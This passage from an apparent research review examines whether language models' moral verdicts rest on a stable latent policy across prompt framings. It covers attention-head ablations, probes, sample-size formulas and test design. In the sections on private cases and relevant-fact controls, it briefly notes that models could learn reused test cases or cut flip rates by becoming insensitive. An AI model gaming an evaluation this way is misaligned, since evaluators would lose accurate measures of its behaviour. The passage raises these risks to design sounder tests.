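A head's share is its effect as a percentage of the total across the model's heads, so if a model had three heads with effects of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, their shares would be 60%, 30% and 10%. The researchers had already used a separate set of pairs to pick ten heads in each model that seemed important for moral answers. These heads had the same share for moral pairs as for pairs about other norms when the prompt contained "morally" (a ratio of 1.00), and nearly the same when it didn't (0.90).

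The heads also affected the answers to other prompts. On 400 scenarios from an existing ethics benchmark, removing them cut the difference between the models' answers to acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads. So these models have a common mechanism that helps them evaluate conduct under more than one form of prompt. This is some evidence against the view that each wording produces its verdict through a separate mechanism.

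But Liga and colleagues did not study cases in which framing flips a verdict. The two phrases in each moral pair described different conduct, and the difference was usually obvious. The same heads may carry the effects of both the framing and the facts. Their output would then flip whenever the verdict did, so a shared mechanism for judging could still produce unstable judgments.

Another of their results shows how easily a search can find the wrong thing. They looked for features, which are directions in the activations that a separate program learns to pick out. Features that seemed to detect moral content mostly responded to the word "morally". In one test, these features' average activation on moral prompts fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when "typically" replaced "morally". Adding "morally" to neutral prompts raised it from 0.001 to 0.096.

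*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different hypothesis, that the vocabulary of a prompt determines which features become most active and the model then forms its answer within that frame. In 54 moral prompts, some of the most active neurons had descriptions related to the setting, such as the mechanism for diverting a trolley. About 5% of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics. The study observed the neurons without altering them, so it leaves open whether the setting-related neurons affect the verdict.

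Researchers can also use probes to look for the kind of reasoning behind a verdict. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) uses them to predict which ethical frameworks a model draws on at each of four reasoning steps. This could help show whether new wording changes the considerations a model starts from. But experimenters would have to separate the kind of reasoning from the verdict, because a pattern found by comparing rule-based condemnations with outcome-based approvals could represent either. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026) addresses this by pairing each kind of reasoning with each verdict.

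A complete test would start with cases where a rewording flips the verdict. Experimenters would train a probe under some framings, check it under others, and compare it with a baseline that uses only the visible text. They would then alter the internal pattern the probe detects and see whether the verdict changed under every framing. If the pattern stayed constant through the original flips and altering it changed the verdict, this would be strong evidence for a latent policy, and the flips would probably arise when the model turns its judgment into an answer. If every pattern that affected the verdict flipped with it, that would favor the no-latent-policy hypothesis.

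Failing to find a constant pattern would be much weaker evidence, because the probe may be too simple to detect one. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) reports that linear probes recovered only part of how people sort cases into moral categories. The best model's probe explained about a quarter of the variation (R² = 0.26). The model might represent the rest in a way a linear probe can't detect, or might not represent it at all.

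### Giving the same private cases to every new model

Researchers who compare successive releases should keep their cases private, because a developer could train on public ones, intentionally or not. Even private cases reach the developer when researchers send them to its model, so researchers should hold some back for later releases. If the flip rate falls on the reused cases but not on the fresh ones, the model has probably learned the reused cases.

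If the flip rate fell steadily on both sets, under many kinds of framing, that would be evidence against "never small". If it leveled off well above the noise floor even though developers were training against it, that would support the pessimistic view. Neither trend would show whether a latent policy exists, because training could create stable verdicts where there were none or fail to uncover existing ones. The rate could also fall because models became more decisive, so the researchers should record changes in probability as well as flips.

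The number of cases matters. To tell a flip rate p₁ from another rate p₂ in two separate groups of cases, the approximate number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the rates are equal. The 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference of this size, at 80%. For rates of 10% and 5%, n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0475) / 0.0025, or about 430 cases per group. The table shows how n grows as the rates get smaller.

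| Flip rates to tell apart | Independent cases per group |
|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | about 200 |
| 10% and 5% | about 430 |
| 4% and 2% | about 1,140 |
| 2% and 1% | about 2,300 |

Many rewordings of a few stories provide less information than the same number of independent cases. If 430 prompts consist of ten stories in 43 versions each, and flips within a story correlate at 0.1, they provide about as much information as 83 independent cases. Giving both models the same cases can reduce the number needed. If one model flips on 10% of cases, the other on 5%, and both on the same 4%, about 220 cases are enough. These figures assume the researchers have already separated flips from random disagreement.

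No number of cases can establish that the true flip rate is zero. If a model flipped on none of 430 cases, its true rate could still be as high as 0.7% (a one-sided 95% bound). That result would refute the claim that flips must remain common on such cases, but not the claim that some will always occur.

### Including changes that should alter the verdict

Each of these tests also needs cases in which a relevant fact changes, since a model can lower its flip rate by becoming less sensitive to everything. Libert and colleagues similarly warn against using their scores as a training reward, because a model might raise most of them simply by holding one firm preference.

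The changes treated as relevant should be ones that nearly everyone accepts as relevant. Liga and colleagues had five people rate their pairs without knowing the intended categories, and kept only the pairs for which at least four raters agreed with the intended category. Ajayi and colleagues had a language model argue both for and against the claim that each step on their value ladders was a real improvement, ten times per step. An experimenter could use such arguments to find doubtful changes, then have people judge them.

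These changes can also help distinguish the two hypotheses. Suppose a model blames Anna for taking the car with probability 0.8 when Ben tells the story and 0.3 when she does. The experimenter adds to both accounts that Ben had agreed to lend her the car. If the model has a stable judgment plus an error that depends on who narrates, the new fact should shift the log-odds by a similar amount in both. A shift of −2 would lower the probabilities to about 0.35 and 0.05. If the fact matters only when Ben reports it, the wording also affects how the model weighs the fact, which is closer to what the no-latent-policy hypothesis predicts. That result would be ambiguous if the model had reason to trust Ben more on this point, since the admission weakens his own complaint. Having an independent witness confirm the agreement in both accounts would largely remove that explanation.
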